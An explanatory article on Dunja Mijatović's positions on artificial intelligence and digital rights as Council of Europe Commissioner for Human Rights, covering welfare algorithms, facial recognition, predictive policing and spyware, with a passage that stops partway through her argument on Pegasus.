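# Dunja Mijatović on AI and digital rights as Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights, 2018–2024

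## The Commissioner's office and her general case for regulating AI

Dunja Mijatović, an expert in media law from Bosnia and Herzegovina, was the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights from April 2018 to March 2024. She made artificial intelligence one of the themes of her term, writing and speaking about police and state surveillance, online platforms, and software that decides on welfare benefits. She could visit governments, publish what she found and argue for changes, but she had no power to ban anything.

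The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union, though its members include every EU country, as well as the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine. Governments are represented in its Committee of Ministers, and national parliaments in its Parliamentary Assembly. Its best-known institution is the European Court of Human Rights, which, unlike the Commissioner, can issue binding judgments that a state has violated someone's rights.

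### What the Commissioner can and cannot do

The Committee of Ministers created the office in May 1999. In the founding resolution, the Council of Europe (1999) defined the Commissioner as a "non-judicial institution" and barred the office from taking up individual complaints. Governments must let the Commissioner travel and promptly supply the information she requests. She may contact them directly, act on information from anyone, and issue recommendations, opinions and reports. But no article obliges a state to follow her recommendations, and her office may help fix faults she finds in a country's law only if that country agrees.

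Most of the Commissioner's work follows from country visits. According to the Council of Europe, the Commissioner meets ministers, judges and campaigners, visits places such as prisons, psychiatric hospitals and asylum centres, and may then send the government a letter or report with recommendations. Between visits, Mijatović gave speeches, issued statements and published Human Rights Comments, short articles each setting out a position on one theme. The Commissioner can also intervene as a third party in cases before the European Court of Human Rights, in writing or at a hearing.

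The Commissioner's mandate includes working with national human rights structures (ombudsman offices, equality bodies and human rights institutions) and encouraging states to set them up where they are missing. This matters for AI because many of these offices can take a complaint from one person about one decision, which the Commissioner cannot do. A Commissioner concerned about bad decisions made by software therefore has good reason to want these offices to understand the technology.

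Mijatović had held a similar office from March 2010 to March 2017, as Representative on Freedom of the Media at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a body of 57 states in North America, Europe and Central Asia. Her task, according to the OSCE's official biography, *Dunja Mijatović*, was to give early warning when a state obstructed the press and to point out the shortcomings to its government. In *Interview with Dunja Mijatović, OSCE Representative on Freedom of the Media*, the journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein (2016) asked her what she was doing about Turkey's closure of more than 125 media outlets, besides condemning it. Mijatović replied that she raised cases with the foreign minister and that her office had held seminars for some 160 Turkish judges and prosecutors, but she called the Representative's voice "the most important tool by far".

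The Commissioner's position is more secure than the OSCE media post in one respect. The OSCE's states have to agree on who holds the media post, and in 2016 they could not agree on a successor in time, so they extended Mijatović's mandate by a year, which the OSCE (2016) presented as welcome news. *Never give in, never give up* (OSCE, 2017) records that when she gave her final report, she told the states' delegates it was their job to protect the mandate. A Commissioner needs only a majority in the Parliamentary Assembly, which chooses from three candidates put forward by the Committee of Ministers. She serves a single six-year term, so no government can use the prospect of a second term to influence her.

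Her interest in the internet also long predated the AI debate. She helped found Bosnia and Herzegovina's communications regulator in 1998 and wrote her master's thesis on the internet and freedom of expression. In the 2016 interview she named attacks on journalists and attempts to restrict the flow of information online as the two main problems for media freedom. This background may explain why automatic filtering of users' posts worried her from her first text on AI onwards.

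### The rights she relied on

Most of her legal argument rests on the European Convention, in full the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950). Five articles come up again and again in connection with AI:

- Article 8 protects private and family life, home and correspondence.
- Article 10 protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive and pass on information.
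- Article 11 protects peaceful assembly and association.
- Article 13 entitles anyone whose Convention rights a state has violated to an effective remedy before a national authority.
- Article 14 prohibits discrimination, but only in the enjoyment of the other Convention rights. A complainant has to connect it to one of them, such as private life.

A state may interfere with the rights in Articles 8, 10 and 11 if it has a basis in law, pursues one of the aims listed in the article (such as public safety or the prevention of crime), and does no more than is "necessary in a democratic society". Most governments can easily name an aim for a fraud-detection program or a police camera. It is usually harder to determine how much intrusion that aim justifies, and with what safeguards.

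The Convention binds states, and under Article 34 a person can bring a complaint to the Strasbourg court only against a state. This restriction matters a good deal for AI, because companies build most of it.

### The 2018 Comment

Mijatović published her first position on AI, the Council of Europe Human Rights Comment *Safeguarding human rights in the era of artificial intelligence*, on 3 July 2018, three months into the job. openDemocracy published a shorter version the same day as *In the era of artificial intelligence* (2018). Her main complaint was that institutions were making decisions about people on the basis of AI systems with "no transparency, accountability or safeguards" in how the systems are designed, how they work and how they may change over time. If a system's behaviour changes after an authority has approved it, a single check at the start is not enough.

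In Mijatović's account, people pass their biases to an AI system, knowingly or not, and the system reproduces them. This makes the system more dangerous than an openly prejudiced official, because its results appear objective and the people who act on them may not question them. She saw risks to privacy, equality, press freedom, and freedom of expression, assembly and movement.

The evidence in the Comment is brief. Mijatović mentioned studies in which Google was more likely to show adverts for highly paid jobs to men than to women, a May 2018 study by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency on how AI can amplify discrimination, and software that had wrongly excluded people from healthcare and disability benefits. These examples show that the problem exists but not how common it is, and they do not support the unqualified "no" in her main complaint. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation,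 which restricts some fully automated decisions, had begun to apply only weeks earlier. By the following February she was saying "little or no transparency", which is easier to defend.

Her remedies begin with existing law. She pointed out that the Strasbourg court's judgments limit surveillance and require states to give people a way to challenge it. She also cited the 2018 update of Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. In May 2026, the update still had 34 of the 38 ratifications it needs to enter into force, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026).

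She was right that the European Convention applies to AI, but when her Comment appeared in 2018, the case-law offered general principles and little guidance on whether a particular system was lawful. More than six years later, the court's registry wrote in *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that both regulation and case-law on AI were still in their "initial stages". The court has since had to decide cases on the impact of technology and machine learning (European Court of Human Rights, 2025), but Verfassungsblog's *AI and Human Rights at the European Court of Human Rights* (2025) still expected the judges to proceed case by case, building on older judgments.

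Beyond existing law, Mijatović wanted states to make sure that companies uphold human rights standards, since companies design and program most AI systems. She asked for enough transparency that people could understand the reasoning behind a decision and challenge it. She also wanted states to fund "AI literacy", meaning public education about what the technology does and what it implies for people's lives, and to equip national human rights structures to deal with new types of discrimination.

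In her last sentence, she called for "strict regulations" to stop AI from turning into a modern Frankenstein's monster, but did not say what they should contain. New rules could complement the existing ones she had discussed for several paragraphs. The Convention mostly works after somebody has suffered harm, gone through the national courts and perhaps reached Strasbourg years later. Its text does not explicitly require a benefits agency to test its software before using it or to tell claimants that it uses any, and new rules could require both.

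### "I cannot sue an algorithm"

Mijatović took the argument further in February 2019 at an AI conference in Helsinki, held by the Council of Europe and Finland, then chair of the Committee of Ministers. In her speech, the Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence and human rights* (2019), she said that if a state actor harmed her she could take the state to court, "but I cannot sue an algorithm for harming me". She warned that unchecked AI might uproot a system of human rights protection that Europe had spent 70 years building.

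Taken literally, the line that nobody can sue an algorithm proves very little, because the organisation that uses the algorithm can be held responsible. Courts have mostly taken this approach.

The clearest European example came a year after the speech. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Several civil society groups and two private individuals, joined by a trade union confederation, sued the state and won in February 2020. The judges applied the European Convention on Human Rights, the law Mijatović had called a starting point. They held that the legislation behind SyRI failed the Article 8 test because it did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and respecting private life. The use of the system was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", according to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of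 European Convention on Human Rights*, and the legislation had no binding effect.

Companies can lose too. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a customer had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot said he could apply after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund, denying that it was liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal member understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision was made under Canadian negligence law and does not bind European courts, but a European judge seems unlikely to find the airline's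 argument more persuasive.

Yet both cases were unusually easy to prove. The Air Canada customer had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and the airline's own website contradicted it. He won even though Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. In the Dutch case, the government also refused to disclose meaningful information about how SyRI drew its conclusions (Human Rights Watch, 2020). That secrecy counted against the state because the claimants were challenging the legislation as a whole. Someone who wants to show that a risk score was wrong about them in particular is in a much weaker position, because they need the information that the authority is withholding.

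People often will not know that there is anything to contest. In Mijatović's example of the job adverts, a woman who never sees the advert for the well-paid job has no refusal letter and no decision to appeal against. To discover the pattern, someone would have to compare what many men and many women see, which an individual claimant can rarely do.

Responsibility can also be harder to assign than it was for an airline with a chatbot on its own website. Suppose a city buys a scoring tool from a company, which trained it on records from another agency. If the scores are skewed, each of the three can blame the others. The European Court of Human Rights offers only partial help, because a person harmed by a company has to argue that the state failed to protect her.

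So the gap in accountability has more to do with evidence than with the lack of anyone to sue. The 2018 Comment was more accurate on this than the Helsinki line, since Mijatović had asked there for transparency so that people could challenge decisions. Her other Helsinki proposals also fit this reading. Independent oversight, state monitoring of AI systems and stronger national human rights structures would all give the job of finding out what a system does to someone better placed than the person it harmed. She illustrated the role of national human rights structures with complaints about Estonian disability benefits and French university admissions.

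Near the end of the speech, she made her other new point in one sentence: "Injecting ethics into the deployment of AI systems is not enough." She did not explain why, but the rest of the speech suggests a reason. States have a legal duty to protect people's rights, including against companies. An ethics code creates no such duty, and someone treated unfairly by a company cannot enforce its principles in court merely because it published them. A few paragraphs earlier, though, Mijatović had praised the Council of Europe's own ethical charter on AI in the courts as an important building block, so she was not against ethics codes as such.

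She was less forceful about how states should make companies comply. She said states should engage "more resolutely" with the industry and "push" firms to assess how their systems affect human rights. These are fairly weak measures for someone who thought ethics insufficient, although she added that states should act whenever an AI system infringes people's rights.

### From the 2019 recommendation to the end of her term

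She made the case in more detail in May 2019 in "Unboxing Artificial Intelligence: 10 steps to protect human rights", a recommendation to member states that, like everything the Commissioner issues, is advisory. Its first step is a law requiring public authorities, before using an AI system, to carry out a human rights impact assessment, which checks how the system could affect people's rights. Other steps concern transparency, independent oversight, discrimination, data protection and access to remedies.

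In Helsinki Mijatović had promised to keep AI among her priorities "during my whole mandate", but her office's list of items tagged as artificial intelligence suggests a less even effort. Of the 13 items from her term, six date from 2019 and none from 2020 or 2022. The pandemic and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine probably explain much of this, since both gave her more urgent work. The count is also a crude measure, because a country report on another subject can include findings about software. For example, she took up Estonia's automated benefit decisions while looking at the rights of older people. Still, she did not publish a full review of what states had done with her advice until the 2023 follow-up, ten months before she left office.

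## Automated decisions in welfare, care and education

Mijatović visited Estonia in June 2018, two months into her term, to look at the rights of women and older people. Estonia runs much of its administration online, and NGOs told her that software had made bad decisions in a recent reform of disability benefits. When she spoke about AI in Helsinki in February 2019, her two main examples were this case and Parcoursup, the French system for university admissions.

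### Estonia's work ability reform

Mijatović (2018) described the Estonian case in three sentences of *Report of the Commissioner for Human Rights of the Council of Europe*. She wrote that "machines and algorithms" had automatically re-evaluated people's incapacity levels. The records in the national e-health system were incomplete, claimants had no in-person interview, and some people with disabilities, including older people, reportedly lost benefits. She did not say how many people lost benefits or name the NGOs that had told her. She urged the government to investigate the errors and prevent them from recurring.

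Estonia's work ability reform was meant to replace incapacity pensions, which 97,459 people were receiving at the start of 2016, with a system that assesses what work a person can still do. The Unemployment Insurance Fund began these assessments in July 2016. *State's activity upon preparing for the work ability reform* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office of Estonia, found that seven months later some of the necessary health data were missing and the rest were of poor quality. The Fund had to ask clinics and hospitals for more information in almost half of all cases.

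This supports what the NGOs said about the records but makes it less likely that software was deciding alone, since the Fund was noticing gaps and asking about them. The Estonian Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications' *Work ability support system* describes the current procedure, in which an expert doctor assesses the claimant from the application and health records. The doctor arranges a visit if the two differ significantly or if the records contradict each other. Estonia may have relied more on automation in 2018, or the NGOs may have been describing a procedure in which a doctor read a file and never met the patient, though the result could be much the same for a claimant with few medical records.

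It is unclear whether Estonia held the investigation Mijatović asked for. In December 2025 the National Audit Office of Estonia (2025) found that the share of people receiving the allowance had not fallen significantly since the reform. So the new system probably did not push huge numbers of people off benefits, though many could still have been wrongly refused.

Claimants gained some protection a year after Mijatović's report, when the Estonian Supreme Court, the Riigikohus (2019), ruled that agencies must give reasons that the applicant can understand, if necessary by explaining the assessment method in simple language with examples. In that case, the Fund had found that a claimant's work ability was not reduced. When the claimant objected, the same expert doctor reviewed the health data again and reached the same conclusion. A second agency then relied on that opinion to refuse disability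 status.

Claimants are still partly responsible for keeping their records complete. Under the *Work Ability Allowance Act* (Riigi Teataja), anyone who applies consents to the use of their health data. EPIKoda, the Estonian Chamber of Disabled People, advises applicants to see a doctor in the six months before applying and to mention the application, so that the doctor enters the right information. Applicants who have not heard this advice may end up with the kind of file the NGOs were worried about.

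### Older people online and care robots

Mijatović also worried that older Estonians could not reach services that had moved online. In 2016, 47% of people aged 65 to 74 went online weekly, compared with 85% of the general population, and there were no figures for people over 74. New laws appeared only online. She accepted that e-government helps people who have trouble leaving home. The state was running free computer courses in Estonian and Russian, and she asked it to find out what was keeping older people offline and to collect the missing figures.

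Mijatović also discussed care robots, a more distant prospect. The idea understandably appeals to local governments. The care home she visited in Kohtla-Järve, for example, had room for 140 residents, with seven staff on duty by day and three at night. Tallinn was already testing alarm buttons, remote checks of blood pressure and blood sugar, and medical consultations by video. Robots might later help people move, wash and eat.

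Mijatović thought that care robots could let people live at home for longer and give them more privacy when washing. But she wanted older people to have a real choice about using them, and enough information to make it. Monitoring devices collect intimate data, and a machine that keeps someone with dementia safe may also restrict where they can go. She also worried about loneliness, and cited a study in which some older people said they most missed chatting with the carer or nurse. She judged a robot by whether it benefits the older person, not only by whether it saves money. She based these concerns on research and a UN expert's warnings, not on any case of harm in Estonia, so she asked the government to consider writing guidelines.

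### Parcoursup

In 2018 France introduced Parcoursup, a national platform where applicants submit their choices, and more than 812,000 people registered in the first year. Committees at each institution examine the applications, and some used software to produce a first ranking. UNEF, the national students' union, was one of a group of unions and associations that complained to the Defender of Rights, the French ombudsman, on 20 July 2018, according to its statement *Parcoursup* (2019). A senator and the head of the council in Seine-Saint-Denis, a poor department next to Paris, also complained. The complainants objected that the criteria were secret and might disadvantage applicants because of where they lived or their social situation.

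In her Council of Europe speech in Helsinki, Mijatović mentioned two decisions that the Défenseur des droits had issued "last January". One of them dates from 21 December 2018 and has little to do with algorithms. In that decision the Défenseur des droits (2018), acting on his own initiative, criticised the ministry for publishing its instructions on support for disabled applicants three days before the deadline for completing applications. He asked the ministry to ensure that committees did not penalise disabled applicants for an unusual school record.

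Only the decision of 18 January 2019 bears on her argument. The ministry had published the code of the national platform, but a 2018 law exempted the local committees from publishing how they ranked applicants. Applicants could ask for the criteria and the reasons after being rejected. The minister argued that committees needed some secrecy to stay independent, and that removing it would push them towards automated decisions. The Défenseur des droits (2019) replied that publishing the criteria and their weights would not reveal what a committee had thought of any one applicant. He recommended publishing them before people apply. This seems right, since applicants who learn the weights only after a rejection can no longer use them to choose a course.

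He was more cautious about discrimination. French law forbids discrimination in education based on residence, and the state assigns most pupils to a general or technological lycée according to where they live. A committee that favours certain schools may therefore favour applicants from certain areas. The Defender said this could amount to discrimination if it excluded applicants because of where their school was. One Paris university admitted that some of its committees had used a fixed setting that gave an advantage to every lycée in Paris. They had misunderstood the rules on limiting applicants from outside the area.

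The other part of the complaint about residence concerned those limits. The ministry pointed out that 64.8% more pupils from Créteil, the education district east of Paris, had received at least one offer in Paris than in 2017. But the number who accepted one fell by 0.4%, so the Defender doubted that their access had improved. By then, the minister had decided to treat the whole Paris region as one area when setting the limits for non-selective courses.

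The Defender found no university that had fully automated its selection, but his evidence was limited because only four of the eight Paris institutions he wrote to replied. The minister had told him that no university course systematically used applicants' school of origin. But in *Manque de transparence de Parcoursup*, the MP Sylvia Pinel cited a French Court of Auditors report, according to which 20% of the most oversubscribed non-selective courses took the school into account in 2019.

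UNEF also challenged the secrecy rule in court, and the case reached France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel (*Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020*, 2020). The court upheld the rule on condition that institutions publish their criteria after each admissions round and state how far they used algorithms. This was less than the Defender had wanted, because the information still comes too late for that year's applicants.

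### Biased data, missing data and secret criteria

Mijatović's equality argument is that AI appears objective but reproduces people's biases, mainly because its data is biased. In the Council of Europe Comment of July 2018, she also blamed a lack of diversity among the people who design AI.

Her example of Google showing adverts for highly paid jobs more often to men probably comes from a 2015 study by Amit Datta, Michael Carl Tschantz and Anupam Datta. They ran simulated web users that differed only in the gender set in their Google profile, sent them to job sites, and recorded the adverts they were shown afterwards on a news site. Adverts for a career coaching service that promised executive jobs paying over $200,000, rather than for actual vacancies, appeared 1,852 times for the "men" and 318 times for the "women". The researchers could not tell what caused the gap. Google's software might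 have learned it from users' clicks, which would fit Mijatović's argument, or the advertiser might have chosen to target men.

Neither of her European cases is clearly about biased data either. In Estonia the problem was missing data. A seriously ill person may have little on file, perhaps because they rarely see a doctor. Better records would help, as would an interview where the claimant can explain what is missing from the file.

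Parcoursup's main problem was undisclosed criteria. Staff set the software to favour Paris schools because they had misread a rule; the software had not learned to do so from past prejudice. If the university had published its settings in advance, someone in the suburbs would probably have noticed the mistake.

Biased data is harder to correct. Suppose a benefits agency has for years sent most of its inspectors to one neighbourhood. Its files will contain more fraud from there, and software trained on those files will keep sending inspectors back. The system will be unfair even if the records are complete and the criteria are public. An interview will not help an honest claimant much, because the investigation is already the harm. As with the job adverts, people can detect the unfairness only by comparing how the system treats different groups.

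### "Digital welfare"

By January 2021 Mijatović saw such errors as part of a trend. In the Council of Europe's *Human Rights in the Era of AI*, a speech she gave during the pandemic, she said digital systems were increasingly calculating and paying benefits without human involvement. She said "this digital Wild West" could not be allowed to go on, and warned states against rushing into more "digital welfare" on the sometimes mistaken assumption that it would be faster, better and cheaper.

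Five days earlier the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which its tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Mijatović did not name the case, but spoke of several failures that had hit large numbers of beneficiaries. She called these proof that "we cannot rely on the decisions made by algorithms". This goes too far, as officials make mistakes as well, and she gave no figures to compare the two. What she asked for was more moderate:

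- Authorities should know a system's flaws and its possible effects on human rights before they use it.
- They should tell people when and how they are using AI, especially in welfare, health and justice.
- People should be able to reach a professional on request and without delay, because they often cannot opt out of a public service.
- States should work out in advance what legislation oversight requires, and what happens if something goes wrong.

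A prior assessment could well have caught the Estonian problem, which auditors found within months of the launch. Access to a human is a less reliable safeguard. In the Estonian Supreme Court case, a doctor reviewed the claimant's file twice without changing the result. The value of human review depends largely on whether the reviewer has new information and is willing to change the first decision.

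### What states had done by 2023

In the 2023 follow-up, *Human rights by design*, Mijatović found states' efforts inconsistent. Many states limited impact assessments to certain industries or certain rights, and most frameworks were voluntary for companies. Governments often referred to ethics where they had legal obligations. No member state appeared to have consulted the public specifically on AI and human rights, or on buying or using a particular system. In Sweden, a 2022 study found that public authorities had some awareness that AI could discriminate but did not check for this systematically.

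There was more progress on transparency. Helsinki and Amsterdam launched public registers of their AI systems in September 2020, and Greece passed a law requiring public bodies to keep a register of algorithmic decision-making systems. Claimants can at least learn from a register that there is a system to ask about.

Mijatović wrote that in 2022 the Netherlands became the first member state to make human rights impact assessments mandatory for public institutions that use algorithms to evaluate people. But the follow-up links this claim to a parliamentary motion, which is a request to the government, not a law. She also wrote that the fraud-detection system in the SyRI case had led to mistaken repayment demands that ruined families. This sounds like the childcare benefits scandal, which she seems to have confused with the SyRI case.

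The recommendations are much more specific than her earlier speeches. In discrimination cases, she wanted the burden of proof to shift away from the person complaining. She also wanted courts, regulators and national human rights structures to be able to make developers and users of AI disclose details of their systems, and to halt systems that cause harm. She recommended that public authorities not buy or use a system if they lack the information to assess it properly. This last recommendation is perhaps the most practical, because it gives companies that want a contract a commercial reason to disclose that information.

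The follow-up, published in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, does not discuss generative AI. Its closest reference is a mention of chatbots in the remit of a French ethics committee. Much of Mijatović's advice would still apply to a benefits office that used a language model to draft its decisions, but she did not discuss what is new about these models, including their tendency to invent facts. According to the Council of Europe, a 2025 consultation under her successor did address generative AI.

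The follow-up drew on a meeting in Amsterdam on 30 and 31 March 2023 with 30 heads and senior representatives of national human rights structures. In a statement afterwards, *National human rights structures play a key role* (Council of Europe, 2023), Mijatović said that they must be involved in every part of AI regulation, particularly enforcement. She also wanted independent, well-funded AI supervisors with a duty to cooperate with these structures. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, one such structure, took a bank to a tribunal over automated loan decisions and won.

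Lack of funding is an obstacle. In 2018, Estonia's equality commissioner told Mijatović that AI could bring new types of discrimination and that equality bodies would need special skills to deal with them. The commissioner's office had just lost about 60% of its resources and could not afford to help victims go to court.

### Welfare algorithms since she left office

Michael O'Flaherty, who succeeded Mijatović in April 2024, returned to the subject in Moldova in March 2026. In *Protecting human rights in the digitalisation of social welfare systems* (O'Flaherty, 2026), he was more positive about the technology than she had been. He welcomed the digitalisation of welfare and said AI was already improving client support, office work and fraud detection in some places. But he also called it "a very hazardous undertaking" and mentioned allegations about welfare systems in Serbia, France and Denmark.

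O'Flaherty shared several of Mijatović's concerns, including discrimination, secrecy and older people's access to online services. On access, he cited a newer figure from a survey by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, which found that only one in four people over 65 has minimum digital skills. He added that discrimination can grow through feedback loops, as in the example of the inspectors above. He also raised "automation bias", the tendency of people overseeing a system to trust its answer over their own judgment. This is a serious problem for Mijatović's demand for access to a professional. O'Flaherty proposed training the overseers to watch the system closely, but a close watch may be hard to keep up in an office that bought the software to save time.

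Amnesty International doubts that safeguards can be enough. Its report *Automating Suspicion* (2026) covers risk profiling, meaning software that estimates how likely someone is to break a rule, with cases from nine countries. Amnesty wants states to ban it in social security, migration and law enforcement. It argues that governments train these systems on records collected for other purposes, and that the systems then flag people for resembling past offenders rather than for anything they have done. Amnesty thinks even perfect data would not solve this, because the decision to look for fraud among benefit claimants already directs suspicion at poorer people.

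That argument does not quite justify a ban. An agency that checks for fraud has to choose whom to check, and caseworkers' hunches and anonymous tips can be biased too. Choosing claimants at random would be fairer, but if the profiles work, it would also mean investigating more honest people for every fraud found. Amnesty is more persuasive on whether the profiles work, because it found remarkably little published evidence that they do.

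## Facial recognition, police profiling and spyware

In her first text on AI, a Council of Europe Comment from July 2018, Mijatović worried more about what police could do with cameras than about the software they use to decide whom to suspect. She accepted that facial recognition could be a powerful tool for finding suspected terrorists, but she also called it a potential "weapon to control people" because governments could now easily watch someone permanently.

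Facial recognition software measures a face and compares it with stored images. Police can run it on a photograph after an event to find out who was there, or live on cameras in a street or station to find someone walking past.

### Kashgar and Moscow

In June 2019 Mijatović (2019) spoke at RightsCon, a human rights and technology conference in Tunis. She described how the Chinese authorities were using facial recognition to control Muslims in the city of Kashgar, and told her audience they would be "terribly wrong" to think this did not concern them. She said it showed what close relations between technology companies and security agencies could lead to.

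She took the Kashgar example from a New York Times article. She also said that states had used surveillance to silence critics and were intercepting human rights defenders' communications, but she did not name the states, and she gave no European example of facial recognition.

Mijatović could have found an example of live facial recognition in Moscow, which was within her mandate because Russia belonged to the Council of Europe until March 2022. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the city had equipped more than 3,000 cameras with the technology in September 2017 and extended the system to the metro the following spring. The judgment was the first by an international court on whether a use of facial recognition was compatible with human rights.

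Ten weeks after the Tunis speech, Nikolay Glukhin took the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison over peaceful protests. Police found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel and identified him in less than two days. A week after his protest, they arrested him at a metro station. He was fined 20,000 roubles, about 283 euros, for not notifying the authorities of a solo demonstration with a "quickly (de)assembled object".

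Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell him about it. The judges believed him because the government did not deny his account or offer another explanation for how quickly the police had identified him. This approach helps people who need information that only the authorities have, though they might find it harder to win against a government that answered the judges' questions.

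The court found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. It held that states need detailed rules and strong safeguards for facial recognition, and that live use requires the highest level of justification. Russian law had no such limits and appeared to allow the processing of biometric data in connection with any court case, however minor. But the judges expressly declined to decide whether police use of the technology can be justified in general. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, a commentary on the judgment, Cocito (2024) describes the court's view of facial recognition as "highly intrusive but not inconsistent with fundamental rights".

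Mijatović likewise did not ask for a ban in the 2018 Comment, in Tunis, or in her October 2019 speech to European justice ministers in Strasbourg. In that speech, Mijatović (2019) said human rights organisations had warned of "miscarriages of justice and wrongful arrests" if police used facial recognition to look for suspects in public. Her remedies came from the 2019 recommendation and included oversight by parliaments, courts and experts.

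The warning about wrongful arrests is easy to understand, but it becomes less persuasive as the software improves. Her 2018 warning about permanent surveillance applies however accurate the software is. The Moscow police arrested the man they were looking for, and a more accurate system would have helped them do it faster.

The Moscow case also shows how a system can be used beyond its original purpose. The rules behind the metro cameras concerned transport security, and nobody claimed that Glukhin had endangered it. Mijatović raised this kind of risk in her January 2021 Council of Europe speech, when states were using digital devices to enforce quarantine and trace contacts during the Covid-19 pandemic. She did not say that states should stop using such tools, but she called them "potentially highly invasive", especially if authorities stored the data badly or if it became available for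 other purposes.

### What the EU's AI Act allows

The EU went further than Mijatović or the Strasbourg judges. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A national law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must approve it beforehand unless the case is urgent.

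These exceptions can cover the search for terrorists that Mijatović accepted in 2018, but they would not have allowed the police to look for Glukhin with live cameras. The ban does not cover searches of recorded images, which is how Glukhin believed the police had first identified him. The Act treats those searches as high-risk and sets conditions for them. It does not apply to national security, and it does not bind the 19 Council of Europe states outside the EU.

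Practice also varies within the EU. Walker reports in a 2025 Euronews article, *Racial profiling still rife across the EU, Council of Europe says*, that French police have routinely used facial recognition on the streets for many years. Belgium was considering using it systematically to track convicted and suspected offenders.

### How police data repeats ethnic profiling

In May 2019, Mijatović (2019) wrote in *Ethnic profiling* that ethnic profiling by police was still widespread in Europe. She used a standard definition, under which police engage in ethnic profiling when they rely on characteristics such as race, language, religion or nationality in checks, surveillance or investigations without an objective and reasonable justification. She attributed the practice partly to policies that gave officers too much discretion, which they used to target people because of their skin colour or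 the language they spoke.

Software can leave officers less discretion, but it might not solve the problem. That October, Mijatović told the justice ministers that police were more likely to stop and search minorities and foreigners, and that a system could absorb this bias.

She did not explain the mechanism, which is the same as with the benefits inspectors who keep returning to one neighbourhood. Suppose one person in twenty carries drugs in each of two districts. The police stop 1,000 people in the district with more migrants and 200 in the other, so they record 50 offences in the first and 10 in the second. Software that uses only the recorded offences will rate the first district as five times worse, and the police will send more patrols there.

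A designer could divide the offences by the number of stops and find the same rate in both districts. But this works only if officers record every stop, including those where they find nothing. PACE, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, has considered a report recommending that police give people a receipt after each stop and search. Without such records, it is very hard to tell whether a policing algorithm has learned where crime happens or where officers tend to search.

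The evidence Mijatović had in 2019 was more about a risk than a measured effect. A month before her speech, the Taipei Times (2019) reported on research by the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, for a British government body. The researchers studied software that maps crime or scores individuals, and found that algorithms trained on police data might replicate existing over-policing and in some cases amplify it.

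The European Commission against Racism and Intolerance (ECRI), a Council of Europe body, reported in 2025 that police still profiled people during stops and at borders. According to TRT World's summary of the report, profiling mainly affects Black people, migrants, Roma and Muslims. ECRI's chair, Bertil Cottier, told Walker that no member state was "really immune" and that he feared new technologies would make the problem worse if police abused them. ECRI has long wanted France to record identity checks, and Cottier said France had so far ignored its advice on tracing officers who wrongly stop people.

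A few weeks later the civil liberties group Statewatch published research on Belgium, France, Germany and Spain. *Police racism and criminalisation across Europe increasingly fuelled by digital 'prediction'* (2025) describes police using software to predict where crimes will happen and to profile people as likely criminals, which leads to questioning, searches, home raids and arrests. Statewatch says this is happening despite the AI Act's "apparent ban" on predictive policing, and it wants a complete ban.

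The word "apparent" is accurate because the Act's ban is narrow. It covers AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support an officer's assessment if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. Programs that rank neighbourhoods rather than individuals are generally outside the ban. Statewatch's full report, *New technology old injustice*, notes that most of the systems it found use classic statistical methods, and that some of these may not count as AI under the Act. Such methods can repeat ethnic profiling just as well as neural networks can, so this seems a poor reason to exclude them.

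Mijatović's successor, O'Flaherty, was friendlier towards the police. In his October 2025 speech *AI in policing*, he told a Europol data protection conference in Malta that there was "no doubt" AI could make policing better and communities safer and fairer. He mentioned bias, mistakes and newer systems' tendency to invent facts, and asked for human oversight, well-resourced supervisors and transparent algorithms. He did not name facial recognition or crime prediction.

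The audience and the date probably explain some of this. Mijatović was asking for rules that did not yet exist. By 2025 some politicians wanted to dismantle or simplify them, and O'Flaherty used much of his speech to defend them, calling the European approach "fit for purpose". Statewatch's findings suggest that this is too generous an assessment of the approach to predictive policing.

### The argument against Pegasus

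Mijatović made her most detailed argument about surveillance in January 2023, and it concerned spyware rather than AI. She focused mainly on Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, which says it sells only to government intelligence and law enforcement agencies. Pegasus gives its operator access to everything on a phone, including passwords and encrypted messages, and can switch on the microphone and camera. It is zero-click spyware, meaning it can take over a phone without the owner doing anything. In 2019 WhatsApp fixed a flaw that had let operators install Pegasus with a single missed call and then delete the record of the call.

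Mijatović began *Highly intrusive spyware threatens the essence of human rights* with the leak of more than 50,000 phone numbers, which journalists had reported on 18 months earlier. The numbers belonged to potential spyware targets, so the leak did not prove that all the phones had been infected. One infected phone belonged to Khadija Ismayilova, an Azerbaijani human rights defender who had long worked with the Commissioner's office.

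Mijatović wrote that governments have a duty to keep people safe and that this may require sophisticated surveillance. She then applied the European Court of Human Rights' three tests to the Pegasus spyware.

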